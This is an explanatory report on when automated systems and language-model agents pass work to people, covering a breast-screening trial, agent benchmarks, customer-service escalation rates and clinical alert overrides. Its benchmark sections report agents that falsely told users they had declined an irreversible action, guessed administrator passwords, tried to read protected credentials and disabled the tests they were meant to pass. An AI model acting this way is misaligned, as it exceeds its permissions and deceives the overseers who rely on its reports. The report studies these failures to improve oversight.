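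All of these results come from replaying past decisions. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes the work as theoretical and notes that nobody had tested CoDoC in real clinical use. Radiologists might read scans differently if they knew the software had already removed the easy ones.

### MASAI: deciding how many radiologists read a scan

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported breast screening or the standard process, in which two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software scored each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring scans.

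The score measures the risk of cancer, not whether a scan is unfamiliar. The trial handled some exceptions more simply, by sending scans that the software failed to process through the standard two-reader process. The software gave no score for 368 scans (0.7%). Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that only radiologists with more than two years' experience could take scans from the single-reader list.

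| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The first four rows come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The workload fell by 44% and radiologists found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false positives. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and either before the next screening is due or within two years of the last one.

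Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The data are compatible with a range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper figure is within the 20% limit the researchers set in advance, so the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse on this measure.

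At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial does not show that software can safely clear scans alone. It also can't separate the effect of choosing the number of readers from the effect of marking suspicious areas. The marks may explain much of the increase in cancers detected, since sending most scans to one reader instead of two would not by itself be expected to increase detection.

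A low score can still precede a cancer diagnosis. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* applied the version of the software used in MASAI to past Norwegian scans. The software gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rules, the other 55% of interval cancers would have had one reader. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening and 44.5% of interval cancers. Some of the interval cancers were probably not yet visible on the scan, in which case a second reader would not have found them either.

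## Do language-model agents ask for help when they need it?

The models in the previous section produce a score, and a designer decides which scores send a case to a person. A language-model agent often decides for itself whether to involve a person. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a damaged lamp, and records show she bought two lamps at different prices. The agent can ask her which one she means, pass the case to an employee, or pick one and issue the refund. If it picks the wrong lamp, the refund looks like any other.

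In tests from early 2026, agents usually failed to ask for essential facts. The newest models do much better, but the tests leave out some of the difficulties of asking for help in a real workplace.

### Questions without an answer

Early tests used single questions instead of whole tasks. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The right response was often to decline, express doubt or ask for more information. In one example, a vet has prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give the dog but doesn't mention its weight.

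Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models decline 24% less often on average. The reasoning models often invented the missing information, and some expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. All the models tested are now old, so the exact rates no longer matter much, but later tests found similar behaviour in agents.

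### Choosing whether to act

An agent that decides when to escalate needs to estimate how likely it is to be right and weigh that against the consequences of acting or escalating. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested these two abilities separately. They gave eight models records of real decisions, such as whether a hotel guest cancelled, whether a lender approved a loan, and whether readers considered a Wikipedia comment toxic. Each model made a prediction and then chose to act on it or escalate.

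In the main test, the prompt included a signal of how accurate the prediction was likely to be, such as the statistic that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers then worked out each model's implied threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

| Model | Implied threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
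| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% |

A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were always right.

None of these thresholds is wrong, because the prompt did not include the cost of an error. By the formula in the second section, a threshold of 53% makes sense if an error costs about twice as much as a review, and 92% makes sense if it costs about 12 times as much. But an organisation that replaced GPT-5-nano with the larger GPT-5-mini would lower its threshold from 91% to 53%, perhaps without realising it.

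The researchers then removed the signal and inferred each model's assumption about its own accuracy from its escalation rate. Models were overconfident in 201 (66%) of the 304 combinations of model and case type. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with an assumed accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. However, its assumed accuracy was up to 38 points too low on some loan applications and up to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments. These estimates are indirect, since they assume that a model weighs risks the same way with and without the signal.

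Models were more cautious about moral dilemmas, such as whether a self-driving car should save its passengers or pedestrians. The six models tested on these escalated at least 68% of them, and the signal made little difference. Models may recognise that some decisions are unsuitable for automation when the subject makes this obvious, but it is seldom obvious in a routine insurance claim.

### Teaching the cost calculation

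Telling a model the costs of wrong actions and escalations helps it decide when to escalate if it also reasons about those costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong action cost four times as much as an escalation, which means a model should act only when its action is more than 75% likely to be right. The table shows how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating.

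| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Signal and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Signal and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Signal, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone did not help Qwen3.5-9B. Its predictions became more accurate, but it also escalated less, so it acted on too many doubtful predictions.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and compare the result with 1. At 91% accuracy and a cost ratio of 4, the expected cost of acting is 4 × 9%, or 0.36 of a review, so the model should act. The trained model chose correctly 100% of the time when the costs kept their original wording, even on film preferences, which the training had left out.

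When the researchers removed the signal, the fine-tuned model was right about 84% of the time. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually choosing one between 75% and 85%. If an error costs 50 times as much as a review, the threshold is 98%, so any figure in that range leads to escalation, which is usually right. If an error costs four times as much, the threshold is 75% and the exact figure matters. In that case the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

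The training therefore taught the model the cost calculation but not how to estimate its own accuracy. Shaikh similarly argues, on mathematical grounds, that better calibration reduces costs more than a cleverer decision rule does for agents that pass work to a stronger model. An organisation could supply an accuracy estimate from its records, for instance by telling the agent how often past decisions on similar claims were right.

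When a language model answers the same question several times and its answers differ in meaning, it may be making them up. But agreement is only weak evidence that the answers are right. If an agent always assumes that a customer means the lamp she bought most recently, ten answers will repeat the same mistake when she means an older one.

### Missing facts that appear during the work

In the tests so far, the model sees the whole case at once, but an agent may have to search a database or start the work before it can tell that something is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 tasks, half software repairs and half database queries. People planted three to five gaps in each task. Of the gaps, 42% were missing facts, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions.

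For example, one task requires counting "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining "quick". Another requires statistics about schools in northern California but names schools in the south. The agent can't find or reliably guess what was meant, and it must resolve every gap to complete the task.

Most gaps are hard to see at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request. If agents had to ask all their questions before starting, they would therefore miss most of these gaps.

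The agent can question a simulated colleague, another language model that has a list of the gaps and their answers. If a question targets one of the gaps, the colleague gives the answer. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question".

Trinh and colleagues score the agent's questions with Ask-F1, which combines precision (the share of questions that are relevant) and recall (the share of gaps that the agent resolves).

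Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here are three agents working on a task with five gaps:

| Questions asked | Gaps resolved | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50 | 4 | 8% | 80% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 20% | 33.3% |

The agent that asks 50 questions scores 2 × 0.8 × 0.08 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average of its precision and recall would be 44%, so the formula heavily penalises agents that ask about everything.

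Ask-F1 does not account for the cost of each mistake. Suppose a question takes $10 of an employee's time and each unresolved gap costs $200. The agent that asked 50 questions and missed one gap then costs $700. The agent that asked one question and missed four gaps costs $810, although its Ask-F1 is more than twice as high. An organisation choosing between agents should look at precision and recall separately and apply its own costs.

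In the April 2026 results, the four models completed far fewer tasks when they had to ask for missing facts. With complete information, they completed 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the software tasks, counting a task as complete if at least one of three attempts succeeded. When they had to ask, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 39.3% of the database tasks and 9.4% of the software tasks, or about a quarter overall.

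The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 rarely noticed a gap. When tasked with finding mentorship badges, it ignored the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more questions about the database tasks, but almost two-thirds of them were irrelevant.

In runs where it had no way to ask a question, Claude sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *HiL-Bench*, a summary by the company that built the test, that this happened in nine of 20 failures on database tasks (45%).

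### The ranking in December 2026

Agents have improved a great deal since then. The ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page included these scores on 5 December 2026:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0 |
| Muse Ember 1.0 | 74.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7 |

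The top four models have margins of error of more than four points either way, so their order could easily be due to chance.

The ranking's unlabeled score is almost certainly the share of tasks completed in at least one of three attempts. Most scores correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 300, such as 239 for Muse Wonder, and GPT-5.3 Codex's score of 4.3 is close to its completion rates in the April paper (5.3% and 2.0%) and far below its Ask-F1 (22.3% and 33.2%). The ranking therefore does not show how many unnecessary questions a model asked.

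The text on the page is older than the ranking and still describes Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model, with 24%. That model now scores 38.3% in the ranking, and Scale Labs does not explain the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro also rose, from about 20% to 35.3%, while GPT-5.4 hardly changed. It is therefore safer to compare scores within the ranking than to compare them with those in the paper. The best score in the ranking is now about twice that of Claude Opus 4.6.

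A model that is newer or better at programming doesn't necessarily score higher. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 35.3, slightly below both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Scale Labs lists three agents that complete over 99% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, a related software test with complete instructions. The leading models could probably complete nearly all the HiL-Bench tasks if they had full information, so most of their failures probably come from information gaps they didn't resolve.

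### What the score leaves out

Counting the best of three attempts overstates how reliable agents are in real work, where a company can't retry a payment its agent has sent to the wrong supplier. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, an agent that succeeded 41% of the time would complete about 79% of tasks in at least one of three attempts (1 − 0.59³). Muse Wonder's success rate on a single attempt could therefore be anywhere from about 41% to 80%, though it is probably well above 41% because some tasks are easier than others.

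Every HiL-Bench task also contains at least three gaps, and the instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable colleague is available. In a real workflow, most cases are routine and need no questions. An agent that had learned always to look for something to ask could do well on the benchmark but bother staff with questions about hundreds of ordinary refunds.

The simulated colleague is also unusually helpful, because it is always available and knows every answer. But it can be stricter than a person, since it rejects vague questions and recognised only 91% of relevant questions when the researchers checked it.

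People often leave out the fact an agent needs when they reply to it. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Zhou (2026) recorded 79 sessions in which 19 people answered an agent's questions about planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, people's replies omitted the fact needed to correct it 43% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. An agent therefore needs to check whether a reply settles the question and ask again if it doesn't.

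Zhou also tested whether four leading models could tell which facts mattered. The tasks included facts that would change the best plan and similarly worded facts that would not. The agents uncovered 39% to 52% of the important facts, only slightly more than the 32% to 41% of unimportant facts they uncovered.

### The same instruction in different products

Organisations usually buy an agent as a product that combines a model with tools and built-in instructions. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran several such products on HiL-Bench tasks. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex completed about 7% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Code 3%. Both have a built-in tool for asking questions but rarely used it. Some products' built-in instructions discourage questions once the agent has started work.

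The researchers then added a separate tool for asking a person and tried different instructions. One version told the agent that it must ask and would fail the task if it didn't. With that instruction, Codex's average rose from 0.5 questions to 4.7, and its completion rate rose to 53%. Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions on average, and its completion rate reached 12%.

Claude Code responded better to a different change, which removed an exception in the original instruction that let agents skip a question if they thought the existing code contained the answer. This raised Claude Code's completion rate by 22% in relative terms but did not help Codex, which was already asking about as much as it could. Claude Code's highest completion rate with any set of instructions was still only 15%.

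These products used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so current versions may behave differently. But the results suggest that an instruction that works in one product may have little effect in another, and that it should be retested whenever the product or its model changes.

### Training agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good behaviour, to train Qwen3 32B to ask better questions. The model gained 0.3 points for each relevant question and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also gained points equal to the share of gaps it had asked about.

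With five gaps, an agent that asks five questions and finds four gaps scores 4 × 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.9 points. An agent that asks 50 questions to find the same four gaps scores −2.6, and one that never asks scores 0.

Under these rewards, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, ignoring the final bonus. With the bonus, the threshold falls to about 15% for a task with four gaps. An organisation whose staff have little time could use a larger penalty, so that the agent learns to ask only when a question is more likely to be relevant.

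The training raised Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on database queries and 17 on software tasks, and agents also completed more tasks. Models trained on only one of these kinds of task asked better questions on the other too, although the gains were smaller than from training on the same kind. This is encouraging for organisations that can't build training examples for every workflow. But each test used only 30 tasks, and both kinds of task involved the same simulated colleague, so the models may partly have learned what that colleague would answer.

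### Holding back without refusing everything

HiL-Bench has no tasks that an agent should complete without asking for help. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes such tasks in 263 nearly identical pairs. The agent should complete one task in each pair, but a detail in the other should make it refuse or ask for clarification. In one pair, the agent should write a briefing from a policy document if the records confirm that 2024 is the approved version. In the second task, the file gives the version as 2024 but the official register lists 2025, so the agent should not go ahead.

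Each pair has one task the agent should complete and one where it should hold back. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5%, with Claude Opus 4.7 nearly tied at 59.4%. Gemini completed more of the valid tasks (90.5% against 76.5%), while Claude more often held back when it should have (79.0% against 65.4%). The choice between them would depend on whether missed exceptions or unnecessary escalations do more harm.

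On average, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and held back on 59.1% of those they shouldn't have. Their average score on the pairs was highest, at about 67%, when a necessary tool was missing, and lowest, at about 28%, when two pieces of evidence conflicted. This fits the distinction between exceptions that produce a signal and silent ones, because conflicting records don't cause an error message.

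Agents held back on 58.5% of tasks that would have altered records or sent messages and on 61.8% of tasks that only produced a report, so the risk of changing something did not make them more careful.

Some agents took the irreversible action, then told the user that they had declined to take it. Others cancelled a flight before finding that they couldn't book the replacement. A manager who counted escalations from the agents' messages might record these cases as successes, so it is important to check what the agents did. Language models wrote the tasks and judged many of the replies, although human reviewers considered at least 94% of a sample of the tasks well designed.

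### Asking too late

A question is less useful once the agent has done most of the work. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a fact from an agent's instructions and supplied it at a fixed point in the task. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on one set of tool-use tasks.

| When the agent received the fact | Unclear goal | Missing input |
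|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that doesn't know the goal may build the wrong thing from the start, while one that doesn't know which data source to use can still do some of the work and may find the source itself. Agents that were told the source very late did worse than agents that were never told, perhaps because they had to redo work with few steps left. The groups of tasks were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

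The researchers also ran 300 sessions in which agents could decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%, which is too late to help much with an unclear goal.

This seems to conflict with HiL-Bench, where most gaps appear only after the agent starts exploring. A sensible compromise would be to let the agent read files and records freely but require it to settle any open questions before it changes anything.

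### Carrying on after getting stuck

Agents sometimes keep working after they have enough evidence that they can't finish. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Knowing When to Stop* by adding obstacles to 102 software repairs, such as a folder the agent had no permission to change. With some of these obstacles, the agent could make progress again only if a person stepped in. Agents found enough evidence of this in 98.6% of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 34% of runs continued to the 80-step limit.

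Some agents also tried to get around the obstacle. They guessed administrator passwords, tried to read protected credentials, or disabled the tests their repair was supposed to pass. Every attempt the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

Agents could already end a task by reporting that they had not verified the result. The researchers added a tool for escalating to a person, along with instructions on when to use it:

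| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the step limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Average tool calls after sufficient evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs with an unsafe attempt after sufficient evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The effect depended heavily on the model. Kimi K2.5 reached the step limit far less often, while Qwen3-Coder 30B used the tool in only 19.7% of the runs where it needed a person. For Qwen, the researchers tried a simple monitor that looked for patterns such as a refused edit followed by a refused change of permissions, then reminded the agent to consider what it could still do. The monitor raised the escalation rate from 16.3% to 42.5% on a separate set of tasks. The agent could continue when an escalation got the obstacle removed, and the share of blocked repairs it completed rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

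The tool also caused some unnecessary escalations. In ten runs, agents gave up on a temporary fault that another attempt would have cleared. Nine of those runs involved GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. Like software robots, agents need to distinguish faults worth retrying from those that need a person.

Even when an agent stops at the right time, the person may not be able to take over. In an evaluation by another language model, 74.1% of the escalation messages contained enough information for someone to act immediately. Almost all described the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% did not fully describe what the agent had already done or checked. Chen and colleagues recommend that the escalation form include specific fields for saved changes, unfinished work and the results of any tests.

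## How often do deployed agents hand work to people, and what does the rate show?

In a controlled test, researchers know which cases an agent should have passed to a person because they planted those cases. A company that uses an agent in its daily work rarely knows this, but it can easily measure the escalation rate, which is the share of cases or conversations that went to a person. Most published figures about deployed agents are escalation rates.

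### When a coding agent stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks got harder, its questions also increased faster than users' interruptions did.

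This is a good sign, but Anthropic warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. Features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before changing anything, may also affect the count. For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't read the sessions themselves, so Claude sorted the stops by cause:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
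| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Many of these stops probably had little to do with exceptional cases. Offering a choice between two reasonable designs is ordinary consultation, and whether an agent asks for a password depends on what access the user has already given it. The 13% of stops that concerned vague or incomplete requests most resemble the gaps in HiL-Bench.

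Users' reasons for interrupting Claude may reveal more about missed exceptions. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected Claude, and in some of those cases Claude presumably should have asked first. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Users also changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

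The interruption rate nearly doubled with user experience. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks. Either could raise the rate without any change in the agent's judgment.

An intervention rate is more informative alongside a measure of results. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The same drop in interventions would have been a cause for concern if the success rate had fallen.

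### Rates in customer service

Salesforce (2026) reports that customer-service agents on its Agentforce platform passed a steady 32% of conversations to human staff between February 2025 and April 2026. The data cover only businesses that had agents in production every month of that period, so a company that switched its agent off after many complaints would not be in the sample.

Salesforce also says the agents consistently solved seven out of ten chats without human help. Since 32% of chats went to a person, Salesforce seems to count the other 68% as solved. That would include chats where the customer gave up.

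The rate stayed level while the agents' workload grew. According to the news release, they handled 170 times more chats, but according to Salesforce's page for the index, their share of service sessions rose more than 170-fold. If the second version is right, agents started with less than 0.6% of sessions, because a share can't exceed 100%. Businesses may have given the agents easy questions first and harder ones later, in which case the agents could have improved even though the rate held steady. If the later questions were easier, the agents could have become worse.

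Salesforce's own help website has a much lower rate. Executives told VentureBeat in 2025 that the company at first celebrated when its agent passed only 1% of conversations to people. Then staff read the conversations and found frustrated customers asking for a person while the agent kept trying to help. Salesforce made it easier to reach someone, and the rate rose to about 5%. At the site's later volume of 45,000 conversations a week, that increase would send about 1,800 more conversations to people each week.

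The executives also said that the agent resolved 84% of queries by itself. If both figures cover the same conversations, about 11%, or roughly 5,000 a week, were neither resolved nor passed to a person. Reviewing those conversations might reveal more missed exceptions than reviewing the 5% that reached an engineer.

There is better evidence about the judgment of one bank's agent, but it comes only from testing. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), by Atreya, Wagner and colleagues at the British bank NatWest, describes an agent that talks to customers and sorts their reports into fraud, scams and disputed payments. A separate language-model agent detects conversations that should go elsewhere, for instance because the customer seems vulnerable, and directs those customers to a specialist team. This second agent's precision and recall were above 90% in all the main escalation scenarios.

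Precision is the share of escalations that were needed, and recall is the share of needed escalations that the agent made. The researchers measured both with a set of trigger phrases, not with live customers. Real customers may show distress in ways the phrases don't cover.

Precision could also be much lower in daily use than in tests because fewer customers need a person. Suppose half of 1,000 test conversations need one. An agent that escalates 450 of those 500, and wrongly escalates 50 of the others, has 90% precision and 90% recall. If only 50 of 1,000 live customers need a person and the agent is just as good at telling them apart, it will escalate 45 of them and 95 of the other 950, which lowers its precision to 32%.

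### Two agents with the same rate

The first section showed that two workflows with the same straight-through processing rate can miss very different numbers of exceptions. So can two agents with the same escalation rate. Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 cases, of which 100 are exceptional, and each escalates 20% of its cases.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases escalated | 200 | 200 |
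| Exceptional cases escalated | 90 | 30 |
| Routine cases escalated | 110 | 170 |
| Precision | 45% | 15% |
| Recall | 90% | 30% |
| Missed exceptions | 10 | 70 |

Agent B does only slightly better than random selection, since picking 200 cases at random would catch about 20 exceptions. If a review costs $10, a missed exception costs $200 and reviewers make no mistakes, the total cost for 1,000 cases is $4,000 with Agent A and $16,000 with Agent B.

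The people who receive the cases can measure precision by recording whether each one needed a person. Recall is harder to measure, because someone also has to look for exceptions among the 800 cases that the agent completed. A later section covers how to do that.

A July 2026 test by Adelante, which sells customer-service agents, suggests that real models can differ in this way. The company compared 24 models on simulated conversations with customers of a luggage shop. According to its *SupportAgentBench · Methodology & scoring*, the agent should resolve 120 of the cases itself and pass 24 to a person. Another 18 are meant to lead it into an unsafe action, such as sending a free replacement without proof of damage.

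In Adelante's *SupportAgentBench* (2026), six models each escalated 8% of the cases they should have resolved themselves, but they escalated between 75% and 100% of the cases that needed a person. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 match the two agents above even more closely. Leaving out the 18 traps, Sonnet escalated about 37 of 144 cases and missed five that needed a person, while GPT-5.4 escalated about 34 and missed none.

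There were only 24 such cases, so each one changes the score by about four percentage points. A language model played the customers, all of them at one shop, and Adelante has a commercial interest in the subject. These limits make the test a poor guide to which model to buy, but it shows that an agent with a higher escalation rate isn't necessarily more careful.

### What moves the rate when judgment stays the same

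The mix of cases is probably the most common cause. Suppose an agent escalates 5% of delivery questions and 50% of disputed charges. The company then adds a tracking page, and two-thirds of the delivery questions disappear.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery questions | 900 | 300 |
| Disputed charges | 100 | 100 |
| Escalations | 95 | 65 |
| Escalation rate | 9.5% | 16.3% |

The rate rises by more than two-thirds, although the agent treats each type of case as before and employees have less work. A new product could also raise the rate, because customers would ask about problems that the agent's instructions don't cover. Comparing rates within each type of case avoids much of this confusion.

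A change to the agent's software can have an even larger effect. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on most individual and team plans stopped asking users to approve each action from 14 August. A separate classifier now checks the actions and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user, and the old prompts return after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anyone who counted approval prompts as escalations would see the rate drop sharply, even with the same model. The February figures on automatic approval also describe the older default.

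Most of the lost prompts provided little protection. Users had approved 97% of them, but many probably hadn't read them carefully, so the approval rate doesn't show that the prompts were unnecessary. When Anthropic had a research vendor insert one clearly dangerous command into a coding session, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the gap is very large.

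*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent for a financial platform. The language model can propose passing a customer to a person, but ordinary code determines whether that happens, based on the state of the conversation. A manager could therefore change the handoff rate by adjusting that code, without changing the model.

Hiding the contact button lowers the escalation rate, which can look like success. Suppose 300 of 1,000 customers want to talk to a person. If they can all find the button, the escalation rate is 30%. If the company moves the button behind several menus and half of those customers give up, the rate falls to 15%. If the company counts every other conversation as resolved, its reported resolution rate rises from 70% to 85%, even though the agent solves no more problems than before.

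Customers may give up quickly. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a poll of 1,001 American adults in which more than half said they would give an automated system only three minutes. The poll was commissioned by Parloa, which sells such systems, and people may be more patient in practice than they say. Still, it would be sensible to record abandoned conversations separately and check how many of those customers call back.

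Targets make these problems worse, because a manager who has to reduce transfers can do so by making people harder to reach. A strict target can also make missed exceptions unavoidable. If 100 of 1,000 cases are exceptional and the target caps transfers at 5% of all cases, at least 50 exceptions will never reach a person, however good the agent is.

The way a vendor charges can create a similar incentive. The customer-service software company Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Businesses therefore don't pay when the agent fails, but Zendesk earns nothing from a conversation its agent passes on. A business that buys on these terms should probably measure unresolved conversations itself.

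From 1 January 2027, a new law will require companies in California with revenue above $500 million to put a customer through to an employee within 15 minutes or arrange to phone back, according to PYMNTS. Each violation can cost a company up to $5,000. A California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill mentions customers trapped in "chatbot purgatory", an endless loop of automated replies. Escalation rates in the state may well rise in January because of the law, so a rise would not be evidence that the agents had got worse.

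### Klarna hires people again

The Swedish payments company Klarna automated customer service and paused hiring for more than a year while it developed its AI, then began recruiting people again. According to CX Today's *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service*, Klarna had reported that the time to resolve a query fell from 11 minutes to two while customer satisfaction held steady.

Fortune (2025) reported in May that Klarna was recruiting people again because its AI approach had led to lower quality. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, blamed too much emphasis on cost. He also said it was critical for customers to know that they could always reach a human if they wanted.

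The change was smaller than many headlines suggested. Only two people had started work in the new hiring pilot by then. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Klarna had never stopped using people. It still outsourced work to a few thousand human agents, whom it hoped to replace with its own remote workers. Siemiatkowski clarified his comments later that month, and March's (2025) *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* presented the plan as a smarter use of AI rather than a retreat from it.

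It is unclear how quality could have fallen while the published figures looked so good. CX Today suggests that those figures may have worsened later, or that other measures suffered. The two-minute average is also hard to interpret without knowing how Klarna counted customers who gave up, because a customer who leaves after one minute would make the average look better.

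## Why do people override alerts, and which alert designs change that?

A doctor who sees an alert while ordering a drug can change the order or override the alert, which means dismissing it and going ahead. Doctors override most alerts about drug interactions. This may often be reasonable, because dangerous orders are rare, so most of these alerts may well be wrong.

### Why most alerts are false

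Suppose doctors place 10,000 orders, of which 100 are dangerous. The alert has 90% sensitivity, so it appears for 90 of the 100 dangerous orders. It also has 90% specificity, so it wrongly appears for 10% of the 9,900 safe orders, or 990. The doctors see 1,080 alerts, and only 90 of them (8.3%) are right.

| Situation | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
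| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 100 | 990 | 9.2% |
| Specificity rises to 99% | 90 | 99 | 47.6% |
| 1,000 orders are dangerous instead of 100 | 900 | 900 | 50% |

Reducing false alerts greatly raises the share of alerts that are right, while catching every dangerous order barely changes it. The last row shows the original alert used where dangerous orders are ten times as common. A hospital could get closer to that rate by limiting a kidney-damage alert to patients whose kidneys are already weak. Better software doesn't remove the problem of false alerts. Even the sepsis model that declines to predict for unfamiliar patients produced mostly false alarms.

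### How often people override alerts

In the newest pooled estimate, clinicians overrode 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*). Override rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, and estimates of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so the average is a poor guide to any one hospital.

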